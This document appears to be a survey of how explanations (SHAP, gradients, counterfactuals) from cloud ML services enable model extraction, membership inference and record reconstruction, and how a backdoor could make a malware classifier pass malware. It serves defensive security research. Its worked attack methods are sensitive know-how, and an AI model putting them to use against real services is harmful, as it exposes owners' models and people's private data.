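# Threat models for attacks that use explanations from cloud-hosted machine-learning models

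## Cloud models that return explanations, and how attackers on them are described

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) is the business of running trained models in the cloud for other people to use. A user sends an input (a query) over the internet and receives a prediction, without seeing the model's parameters or the data it was trained on. Some services also return an explanation, which is information about why the model made that prediction. Explanations help people find a model's mistakes and contest its decisions. They also give an attacker more information than the prediction alone, and security researchers have studied how much more for several years.

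Each study of attacks that use explanations starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do. Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. The choice matters because a defence that holds against one attacker may be useless against another, or may take far more resources than the likely attackers justify.

### Who owns the model, who queries it and who supplies the data

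*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a customer of a cloud provider uploads data, or gathers it from the public, and trains a model on it. The provider's servers host the model, and users can query it there. The owner usually wants to keep the model's internals secret, since providers regard both the model and its training data as intellectual property (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026, *XposedMIA*).

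Nguyen and colleagues work with a cloud-hosted malware classifier, which is the running example here. A security company hosts a model that sorts program files into malware and goodware (harmless software). The company trains it on a proprietary collection and on files that users submit. For each file, the model computes a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 separates goodware from malware. The user receives the label and an explanation. Because the public can both query the model and supply part of its training data, one person can study the explanations and then submit files designed around what they learned.

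The person who sends a query (the caller) need not be the person the data describe (the data subject). In *SoK*, a survey of 25 attack studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) ask that threat models name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. For example, a bank customer may query a service about their own loan and receive an explanation. A thief who steals that explanation becomes an adversary without having sent the query.

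### What an explanation contains

The commonest kind is the feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP, the best-known method, expresses a prediction as a sum:

g(x) = φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼxⱼ

Here φ₀ is a baseline score, xⱼ is 1 when the explainer includes feature j and 0 when it leaves it out, and φⱼ is feature j's credit. Suppose the malware classifier looks at three features of a file: it opens network connections, is packed (compressed so that its code is hard to read), and carries a valid publisher's signature. With a baseline of 0.40 and attributions of +0.30, +0.20 and −0.25, the score is 0.65, so the classifier labels the file as malware even though the signature lowered the score.

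SHAP bases its credits on Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among players. The explainer adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each feature makes to the score. For example, suppose a model has three features, and network connections raise the score by 0.24 if added before packing and by 0.36 if added after it. Packing comes before network connections in half of the six possible orders, so network connections receive the average, 0.30. With many features there are too many orders to try, so practical tools sample some of them or exploit the structure of the model.

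An attribution of this kind is local, meaning it concerns one file. A global explanation describes the whole model, usually by pooling local explanations. In Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*, the global figure is the mean absolute attribution, which ranks features by importance but drops the signs of the attributions. An attacker who collects local explanations and adds them up can keep the signs and so learn which features the model associates with goodware.

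A second kind of explanation is the gradient, which lists the derivatives ∂f/∂xⱼ, or how fast the score f changes as each feature xⱼ changes slightly. Computing it directly requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network, which rules out ordinary decision trees. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single answer reveals nearly the whole model.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would receive a different prediction. In the example above, the same file without packing would score 0.39 and pass as goodware. The drop of 0.26 is larger than packing's attribution of 0.20 because the attribution is an average over feature orders. Someone refused a loan can use a counterfactual to see what to change. An attacker can use it to find a point just across the model's decision boundary and the direction in which to change the input to get there.

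Other explanations, called example-based, point to data. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, include counterfactuals in this group and warn that showing real data points can itself breach privacy. Influence functions, which estimate how much individual training records contributed to a prediction, are also example-based, but they usually require access to the training process, so they are more useful to the model's owner than to the public.

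### What the cloud providers offer in late 2026

Google has the fullest public offering. It provides feature attributions in BigQuery ML, its database product, and in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The second name is recent, and much of the documentation still refers to Vertex AI. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reports that Google has been consolidating Vertex AI's services. An owner who deploys a supported model can turn on explanations with a checkbox. A request for an explanation then returns both the prediction and the attributions, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*. Google also documents example-based explanations, which return the stored items most similar to the query, typically from the training set.

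AWS closed its explanation tool, SageMaker Clarify, to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, the company plans no new features for it and directs customers to SHAP, the open-source library on which Clarify runs. Existing customers can still use the service. Their endpoints (the network addresses where models receive requests) compute attributions on request and return them with the prediction, according to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* describes a request parameter that overrides the endpoint's own setting on whether to explain. Unless the owner's software screens requests, the caller may therefore be able to decide whether the endpoint returns an explanation.

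Azure's Responsible AI dashboard, a Microsoft tool for examining and auditing models, includes SHAP-based explanations and counterfactual analysis. An older Azure toolkit let owners deploy an explainer beside the model and return attributions with each prediction. Microsoft's *Upgrade deployment endpoints to SDK v2* lists 30 June 2026 as the end of support for that toolkit, though existing workflows can keep running. IBM offers SHAP, contrastive explanations and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. IBM says its governance product, watsonx.governance, also covers models that customers host with AWS or Azure.

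All four companies provide these tools to the model's owner, who decides whether outside users see the output. As of late 2026, it would therefore be easy to build a malware service that returns SHAP values to outside users. Product documentation doesn't show how many owners let outside users see explanations.

### Legal reasons to explain

Laws limit some model owners' choice about whether to provide explanations. In the United States, lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

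The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm owed her, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges required something more readable, a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, and found that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). They added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

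The ruling binds other national courts that face the same question. It also limits how far an owner can use secrecy to withhold an explanation. A firm that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot impose a general ban on access in such cases.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. A person adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system to explain its role in the decision. As of December 2026, this right formally applies. The Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended text that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The law firm Steptoe likewise reads the amendments as leaving alone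 any date they do not specifically address. But Article 86 relies on the rules that classify systems as high-risk by their area of use, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules. Under *Article 113* as amended, they start only on 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the right before then.

None of these duties obviously applies to a malware classifier, which classifies files, not people. A security company that explains its verdicts probably does so because customers find the explanations useful, and as far as these laws are concerned, it could explain less.

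### The vocabulary of attack and defence

Oksuz and colleagues sort explanation-based attacks into three types by goal. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of a model from its answers. In membership inference, the attacker decides whether a given record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs all or part of a private record from the model's outputs. In all three, the attacker only reads what the service returns.

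In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training records to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoning rate is the share of training records the attacker controls, so 1,000 files out of 100,000 is a rate of 1%. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen pattern of features called the trigger. Against the malware classifier, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless files and gets them into the training set, so that the model comes to treat the trigger as a sign of goodware. Malware with the same trigger may then pass as goodware. If the company assigns the labels itself, this is a clean-label attack, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned records. The attacker may not need to, because the files are harmless and "goodware" is the correct label.

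Attackers often prepare on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that they train themselves and can inspect freely. They can compute SHAP values on it without asking the target for any. (Explanation researchers also use "surrogate" for the simple model g in the formula above, which is a different thing.)

Among defences, differential privacy is the one with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one record or one input can change what a system releases. In the central form, a trusted party holds all the records and publishes results through a randomised procedure M. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible results,

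Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller is stricter. At ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely; at ε = 5 the permitted factor is 148, which is not much of a limit. The local form needs no trusted party with a full dataset, because a randomised procedure A scrambles each input before release. For any two inputs x and x′ and any output O,

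Pr[A(x) = O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) = O].

The classic example is a survey on an embarrassing yes-or-no question where each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nguyen and colleagues apply the local form to explanations, scrambling which features appear most important.

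### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model must state at least the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and constraints. In the malware case, the attacker wants to plant a backdoor in the classifier. The classifier should then label malware that contains the trigger as goodware, but classify everything else normally so that the company doesn't notice.

The attacker does not know the model's parameters or the company's proprietary files, but they have files of their own and learn the label and SHAP values for any file they send. They can send queries and submit files that may end up in the training data. It is much harder to specify how many of those files pass the company's checks, and that number matters a great deal.

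Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker tamper with the training data almost freely, but limit the trigger to feature values that already occur in the data. A real attacker must also keep the malware working after altering it to carry the trigger.

Hamdache and colleagues' study describes a very different attacker on a similar service, one who wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. This attacker knows the type and valid range of each feature and the possible output classes, and has a small set of records, as few as about 30, whose membership is already known. They have no access to gradients, weights or the explainer's internals. After calibrating on the small set, they send one query per target and never touch the training data, so screening user submissions would not stop them and a cap on queries would barely slow them down.

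There are three main views on how a defender should fill in the four parts. Oksuz and colleagues say the defender should state exactly what the service discloses, to whom and by what route, and match each defence to that disclosure. Nguyen and colleagues plan for a worst-case attacker, the strongest the defence is meant to withstand, whether or not such an attacker is likely to appear. The third view is that the defender should model the people who actually attack such systems, starting from their access, money and skill.

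## What attackers gain from explanations

Defenders disagree about which attacker to plan for, but they largely accept the same experiments on what explanations reveal. The attackers in these experiments only send queries and read the answers, or obtain an answer meant for someone else, without tampering with the training data.

An attack that uses explanations may succeed without their help. Attackers can copy models and detect training records from predictions alone, and a new attack may beat an old one because it searches better or starts with more data. A fair test gives the same attacker the same number of queries with and without the explanation. Many studies change several things at once, as Oksuz and colleagues point out in their survey, so the explanation may account for only part of the reported gain.

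### Copying the model

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can change a malware file repeatedly until the copy classifies it as goodware, without the company seeing the failed attempts.

The simplest case is a linear model. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 2,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀₀₀x₂₀₀₀ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

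Suppose a service hosts a logistic regression model with 2,000 weights and a bias b. An attacker who sees only scores needs 2,001 queries, because each score gives one equation in these 2,001 unknowns. If the service also returns the gradient of the score with respect to the input, one query is enough. The gradient's entry for feature j is f(1 − f)wⱼ, where f is the score and wⱼ is the feature's weight. At a score of 0.65, f(1 − f) is 0.2275, so an entry of 0.091 means a weight of 0.4. The attacker calculates every weight this way and then uses the score to solve for b. They need to know beforehand only that the model is a logistic regression.

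Gradients also help an attacker copy a neural network. Milli and colleagues analysed this in 2019 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. Such a network behaves like a linear model within each region of the input space. One hidden unit switches on or off at the border between two regions, and an attacker can learn what that unit contributes from the change in the gradient. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker needs on the order of h log h gradient queries to recover a network with h hidden units, if the units' weights are suitably independent. With labels alone, the attacker needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of input features. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give roughly 700 gradient queries and 78,000 label queries.

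In Milli and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger networks, with a lower accuracy target, gradients required about a tenth as many queries as labels. Gradients save queries partly because each answer contains much more data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 labels contain 1,000 digits. Needing fewer queries still matters to an attacker if the service charges for queries or limits them.

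Later researchers dropped the assumption that the attacker has suitable data. Miura and colleagues (2024) let the attacker generate artificial images as queries. Such an attacker normally has to estimate the target's gradients from a great many predictions, but gradient explanations supply those gradients directly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries. A closely matched attack that used only predictions needed 20 million, eight times as many. Even so, a service's operator might well notice 2.5 million queries. Processed gradients, which average the raw values over many nearby inputs or along a path, were less useful on these photographs.

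SHAP values and other feature attributions usually help in a different way, by showing the attacker which features to change in the next query. Oksuz and colleagues built AUTOLYCUS, an attack of this kind in which the attacker sees only labels and attributions. It used 100 queries to produce a close copy of a logistic regression model for breast cancer data. Complex decision trees required more auxiliary data, and attributions for single pixels were too uninformative to help with images. It is unclear how much the attributions contributed to the breast cancer result, because the earlier attack that would serve as a baseline has no published query count for that dataset.

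Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training copies of image classifiers on predictions alone and on predictions with attributions, in the same experimental design. Attributions made the copies more accurate, but the gain depended heavily on the task, with a maximum of 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

Counterfactuals are useful to someone copying a model because each one lies close to the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) trained copies on ordinary queries and the counterfactuals that came back. Their attacker knew each feature's distribution but not how the features varied together. With 1,000 queries on US census data, the copy's fidelity, meaning the share of inputs on which it agreed with the target, was about 93%. Oksuz and colleagues report that even an attacker who knew nothing about the data distribution could outperform a conventional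 attack that had full knowledge of it and eight times as many labels.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) explains that this method wastes some of the information. Suppose a model has one feature and a boundary at 50. The attacker queries the value 10 and receives the counterfactual 51. A copy trained on these two points tends to put its boundary midway between them, at about 30 instead of 50. Wang and colleagues therefore send the counterfactual back as a new query. The service returns a counterfactual for 51, such as 49, and the midpoint of those two points is 50. Their attacker has some samples to send and knows the data format and the number of classes, but not the model's design or parameters. The attack requires a service that also explains favourable decisions. A lender that offers counterfactuals only to people it has refused would not tell an approved customer what would have led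 to a refusal.

An attacker can recover a decision tree's behaviour exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this for single trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. In the paper's example, the model has two features that run from 0 to 1. The attacker queries the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the nearest counterfactual, (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the tree must split that feature at 0.4. The attacker cuts the square there and queries the centre of each piece. In the upper piece, the next counterfactual reveals a split of the first feature at 0.7. When a piece contains no counterfactual, every point in it has the same label, and the attacker moves on. Once no pieces remain, the copy gives the same answer as the target everywhere.

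The number of queries depends on how the splits combine. In the worst case, the tree divides the space into a full grid. If it splits each of two features at 10 values, the grid has 121 cells, and by Khouna and colleagues' bound the attack takes at most 241 queries. The same 20 splits spread over ten features, two per feature, can produce 59,049 cells, which raises the bound to 118,097 queries. Real trees are usually far less regular. In the experiments, the algorithm needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack.

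That comparison doesn't isolate the value of a counterfactual, though, because PathFinding relies on a different leak, an identifier that shows which leaf of the tree each query reached. The new attack also requires the service to find the closest possible counterfactual inside any region the attacker specifies. Many practical tools return a reasonably near counterfactual and don't let the user specify a region. But approximate counterfactuals aren't necessarily safer. When Khouna and colleagues tested the methods of Aïvodji and Wang on the same trees, the methods produced better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

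Little of this work uses security data. In the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, only the study by Kuppa and Le-Khac does. They attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks built for security tasks, and their attacker copied the models more successfully with counterfactuals than with predictions alone. The malware service in the running example returns SHAP values instead, and the closest evidence for that case is the AUTOLYCUS results on simple models.

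### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is most harmful when the records describe people. If a hospital trains a model on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was included may reveal their diagnosis. The author of a new program might want to use membership inference on the malware classifier to learn whether the company already has a sample.

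Most of these attacks exploit the fact that training records often lie further from a model's decision boundary than records the model has never seen. This happens because training adjusts the boundary until the training records lie well within the correct side. Explanations can reveal at least roughly how far a record is from the boundary.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured it through the variance of the explanation. For an explanation with entries φ₁ to φₙ and mean μ, they computed

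Var(φ) = Σⱼ (φⱼ − μ)²

When a point is far from the decision boundary, a small change to any feature barely moves the score, so the gradient's entries are all small and so is their variance. The attacker guesses that the point was in the training data if this variance is below a threshold, which they set by training their own models on similar data. Shokri and colleagues assume the attacker knows the target model's architecture and training settings.

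The attack worked on two datasets, one of shopping histories with 600 features and one of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on image data, and did no better than guessing on US census data and records of diabetic patients. The census and diabetes models had hardly overfitted. The census model was right 85% of the time on both training records and new ones, while the Texas model was right 98% of the time on training records and 52% on new ones. In experiments on artificial data, the signal was almost absent with fewer than about 100 features and appeared at around 1,000.

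Shokri and colleagues also gave an attack various combinations of the explanation, the prediction and the model's loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction was). The attack did only as well as it would have with the most informative input alone, so an attacker who could already compute the loss gained nothing from the explanation. The explanation helps when the service withholds its scores or when the attacker doesn't know the record's true label.

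SHAP values can reveal scores that a service withholds, because anyone who receives the baseline and the attributions can add them up to get the score. Even without the baseline, attackers can compare the scores of different files, because the baseline is the same for each. A company that returns only labels and SHAP values is therefore exposed to attacks designed for services that return scores.

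LIME looked safer than gradients in a 2019 study by Shokri and colleagues, where an attacker with LIME explanations did no better than guessing whether a record was in the training data. They conjectured that explainers like LIME, which query the model on many altered inputs, don't leak this information. But LIME is slow to compute, so they tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records, and at that size even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data.

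Two studies from 2026 have overturned the conjecture. In one, Hamdache and colleagues used the same kind of explanation but ignored its variance. LIME fits a linear model around the record, with coefficients e and intercept b, and the distance from the record x to that model's boundary is

d = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

where ‖e‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. If the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.4, their length is 0.5, and a record for which the linear model gives 0.9 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 from the boundary. The attacker compares this distance with a threshold learned from the records whose membership they already know. On the shopping data, they classified 85% of records correctly.

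Hamdache and colleagues extended the method to counterfactuals, where the distance is how far the counterfactual lies from the original record. The table gives the share of records that each attack classified correctly. Guessing would get 50% right. Of the three counterfactual methods, NICE starts its search from a real record with another label, Wachter's method solves an optimisation problem, and Growing Spheres samples further and further from the original record until the label changes.

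| What the attacker uses | Queries per record | Shopping | Location | Texas hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the predicted label is correct | 1 | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| Labels for many altered copies of the record | 10,000 | 87.4% | 89.2% | 80.3% |
| LIME | 1 | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| NICE counterfactual | 1 | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Wachter counterfactual | 1 | 92.1% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
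| Growing Spheres counterfactual | 1 | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |

The first row is a very crude attack that calls a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly, yet it beats both LIME and NICE on the Texas data. The second row comes from an earlier study with its own target models, so small differences from it mean little. It does show what an explanation contributes in the better cases. An attacker can estimate the distance to the boundary from labels alone, but this takes thousands of queries per record, and one explanation gives a similar answer. The explanation mostly makes the attack less expensive and harder to detect.

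The main results used 270 to 300 known members and as many known non-members to set the threshold, though 20 to 30 of each gave similar results for counterfactuals. With Growing Spheres, a failure to find a counterfactual is also evidence of membership. On the Texas data, the method found a valid counterfactual for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members, probably because members lie further from the boundary and the search stops before reaching it. On the census data, attacks using any of the three counterfactual methods scored between 49% and 51%, in line with the 2019 result.

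An average such as 85% can hide real harm to a few people, because an attacker may be certain about their records while unsure about most others. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members). Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly labels 10 non-members as members. If its true-positive rate is 5%, it also identifies 500 members, so about 98% of the records it labels as members are correct. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would identify 10 members. Hamdache and colleagues don't report this measure.

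In 2023, Pawelczyk and colleagues described an attack that uses a record's distance to its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the model's training data. The attacker needed one counterfactual per record and, in the stronger version, also trained models on similar data. For one combination of home-loan data and counterfactual method, the attack identified 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times the rate for guessing. Oksuz and colleagues report that it was close to random in several combinations on census and diabetes data. The amount that counterfactuals reveal about membership can therefore vary widely with the model, the data and the method.

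*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) is the second study to contradict the 2019 conjecture. It tested attacks on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers, on which the variance attack had failed. The attacker uses only the explanation. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 5.04% of members from SHAP values and 10.26% from LIME. It found 0.95% from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, and 45.44% from Anchors, which looks for a set of features sufficient to fix the prediction.

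These figures assume an attacker who knows the target's architecture and has some of its training data. Ben Hmida and colleagues also ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result, so a typical attempt would do worse. When they gave the attacker entirely separate data, the rate for LIME fell to 4.6%, while the rate for SHAP stayed about the same, at 5.2%. A wrong guess about the architecture could lower the rate much more. With one ill-matched architecture, it fell to zero for three of the six methods they tried.

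These results also call for caution because they depend on where the attacker gets data for the stand-in model. Ben Hmida and colleagues first used the standard setup, in which the stand-in's members and non-members come from the same distribution. Across seven methods, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The rates rose when they took the stand-in's non-members from a different distribution, but it is unclear how much of the rise reflects membership rather than the difference between the two data sources. The experiment shows that explanations leak, but not that they leak more than predictions do, because the attacker never sees predictions.

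Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a test that bears on the second point. Their attacker uses an explanation to rank the pixels of an image, disturbs the most or least important ones, and measures how the model's confidence falls, which differs between members and non-members. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the attack found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Liu and colleagues then removed the explanation and disturbed segments of the image chosen without it. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this version also improved substantially on older attacks, so the repeated disturbance accounts for part of the improvement. The results were also similar for all seven explanation methods, as would be expected if the choice of pixels matters less than the disturbance.

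*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for counterfactuals, testing an attack with and without them on recordings of brain activity. In both cases, the attacker saw the model's confidence scores and held a large sample from the same source as the training data. With counterfactuals, the attacker found more members of the training data, and the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. Precision, the share of records flagged as members that really were, barely changed, from 70% to 71%.

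Some explanations reveal training data directly. An example-based explanation may return the training records that most influenced a prediction, and Shokri and colleagues note that a training record often has a strong influence on its own prediction. An attacker who queries a record and gets the same record back knows that it was in the training data. With carefully chosen queries, Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the whole training set for some models with many features. Records from minority groups were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence. These tests used influence functions on logistic regression, a different setup from what cloud services sell. But a model owner who shows Google's example-based explanations to outside users typically reveals part of the training set too.

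### Recovering the record that an explanation describes

The term "model inversion" covers two different privacy problems. An attacker may reconstruct a record from the model's training data, or the record that a particular explanation describes, which may never have been used in training. For example, a loan applicant's details can leak through the explanation of the bank's decision even if the bank trained its model years before they applied.

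The second problem has an exact solution when the model is linear and the explanation consists of SHAP values. Adding feature j to a linear model changes the score by the same amount whatever the order in which the explainer adds the features. The average over all orders is therefore that same amount, and if the explainer treats the features as independent,

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of feature j)

so that xⱼ = mean + φⱼ/wⱼ. Suppose a bank's model gives age a weight of 0.5 points per year, and the average age in its reference data is 40. A customer's report shows that age contributed 5 points. The customer's age is 40 + 5/0.5 = 50.

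The attacker can learn the weight and the mean by sending two queries of their own, one with an age of 60 and one with an age of 30. The attributions come back as 10 and −5. A difference of 15 points over 30 years gives a weight of 0.5, and an attribution of 10 at age 60 then gives a mean of 40. If the two queries differ in every feature, they reveal every weight and every mean, which also gives the attacker a copy of the model apart from its constant. The attacker can then work out the subject's data from each stolen report without querying the bank again.

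The explanation causes the leak here, because a prediction combines all the features into one number, while SHAP values give a separate number for each. How much leaks about a feature depends on its weight in the model. If the bank rounds attributions to the nearest point, the attacker knows the customer's age to within a year. If the weight on age were 0.05, the same rounding would leave an uncertainty of ten years either way, and if it were zero, the explanation would reveal nothing about age.

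Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker with exact Shapley values can recover the input features of a linear regression model exactly. Commercial tools usually return approximations, and most commercial models are not linear, so in practice the attacker has to estimate the features. In 2022, Luo and colleagues tested how well this estimation works with explanation tools from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. Their attacker sends their own records to the service, collects the SHAP values, and learns a rule that maps those values back to features. The attacker then applies the rule to another customer's report. Luo and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who had no data resembling the customers' records.

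Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked on tools from all three companies. It generally did best against neural networks, though Luo and colleagues also attacked support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The attacker recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, as expected from the linear case. These are the most realistic inversion tests in the survey because the explanations came from products that companies could use. The tests are dated, so they can't establish whether the attack works on the tools on sale in late 2026. But the relationship between features and attributions that Luo and colleagues exploited follows from the definition of a Shapley value, which hasn't changed.

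Image explanations can leak information in a similar way. A saliency map scores each part of a picture, so it preserves some of the picture's layout. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from a prediction and a saliency map, using queries to the model and a separate set of images. The reconstructions were better than those from predictions alone, and they improved further when the attacker had maps for several classes.

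An attacker may also want to learn a single sensitive attribute, such as a person's race or sex. Duddu and Boutet tried to infer these two attributes across four datasets and four types of model, and succeeded more often with explanations than with predictions. Adding the predictions to the explanations didn't consistently help, and sometimes made the attack worse. Explanations leaked the sensitive attribute even when the model's owner had removed it from the data, because other features were correlated with it.

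Reports from the malware classifier could also expose the programs they describe. When a company submits an unreleased program for scanning, the SHAP values in the report describe features of that program. Anyone who obtains the report, for instance from a support ticket or a shared folder, could try to work out what the program contains without access to the file itself, even if the security company never trained on the file. The attacker would first need to learn how the service's SHAP values relate to features, which anyone with an account can do by submitting their own files.

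## The case for naming exactly what is disclosed and to whom

Security researchers usually sort attackers by how much of the model they can see. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and often its training data, a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. An attacker who gets only a label for each query and one who gets a full gradient both count as black-box attackers, yet the one with the gradient can copy a logistic regression model with one query, however many features it has.

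Oksuz and colleagues think the term "black-box" hides differences that determine whether an attack works. They want a threat model to state which asset the attacker is after, what information the explanation carries, and how that information reaches the attacker. Calling the gradient service "white-box" would also be wrong, because the attacker starts without the parameters. An attacker can also change categories, as Salem and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, because a black-box attacker who steals the model can then work as a white-box attacker.

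Researchers had already run into this problem with attacks that use ordinary predictions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) objected that black-box attackers in the literature could make unlimited queries and see the model's full output for each one, which many real services don't allow. They defined separate settings for services that limit queries, return only part of the output, or return only labels.

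Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, later surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. Some researchers had claimed to beat an older attack after giving their own attacker more access. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same access in one such case, the claimed advantage disappeared. They also built the best attack so far for services that return only the top few confidence scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use only the label, so these services should be at least as easy to attack. The published attacks were weaker because researchers had put less work into that setting, so a weak published attack is poor evidence that an interface is safe.

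### The six parts of the description

Oksuz and colleagues write an attack setting as

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

- G is the attacker's goal and the asset it threatens. Copying the malware classifier harms the security company, while membership inference harms whoever supplied or appears in the training data.
- K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, such as its parameters, architecture or training data. An attacker on the malware service might know that it uses gradient-boosted trees and nothing more.
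- O is the prediction output, for example a label or a score. It can't always be filled in from the documentation, because SHAP values can reveal scores that the service withholds.
- A_E is how the attacker acquires the explanation. The entry should also name the kind of explanation, since a gradient and a highlighted image carry very different information.
- K_D is the other data and knowledge the attacker has, including any surrogate models.
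- Q is how many queries the attacker can send, and whether they can choose each one after seeing the last answer.

Knowledge of the model (K_M) and access to explanations (A_E) are separate because a company can hide every parameter and still return explanations that reveal them. The attacker's knowledge of the data (K_D) can matter as much as the explanation. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022), an attacker with data similar to the customers' reconstructed their records to within about 10% of the true values on average, while an attacker without such data could recover only some of the features.

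Q needs a careful definition. One request for SHAP values can make the server run the model many times, so one query may involve a lot of computation and a long answer. A limit per account doesn't cap an attacker's total queries, because the attacker can open several accounts. Filtering out sequences of near-identical queries, as the service does in the threat model of Hamdache and colleagues, doesn't stop an attacker who sends one query per target.

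### Five ways to get hold of an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues found five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation in the 25 studies they surveyed. The most obvious is for the target to release it. For example, anyone with an account on the malware service can upload a file and read its SHAP values.

The attacker may instead derive an explanation that the target never released. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a model this way. The model recognises emotions in photographs of faces and returns only its predictions. They trained a surrogate on other photographs and computed saliency maps from it. They then trained one network to estimate the saliency map from the target's prediction alone, and a second to reconstruct the face from this estimate and the prediction. The reconstructions were nearly as good as when the target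 released its own maps.

In secondary disclosure, the service produces an explanation for one person and somebody else obtains it. Luo and colleagues give the examples of a lender sending explanation reports to an outside firm for analysis and customers posting their reports on social media. People may be careless with these reports because some show only the SHAP values, not the income or age behind them.

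Privileged access means using quantities that normally only the model's owner or an auditor can compute. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, detect training records by estimating how much training on a record affects the model's error on that record. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, but this access may add little accuracy. On four of their target models, the attack was only one or two percentage points more accurate than one based on distance to the decision boundary, which attackers can estimate from labels.

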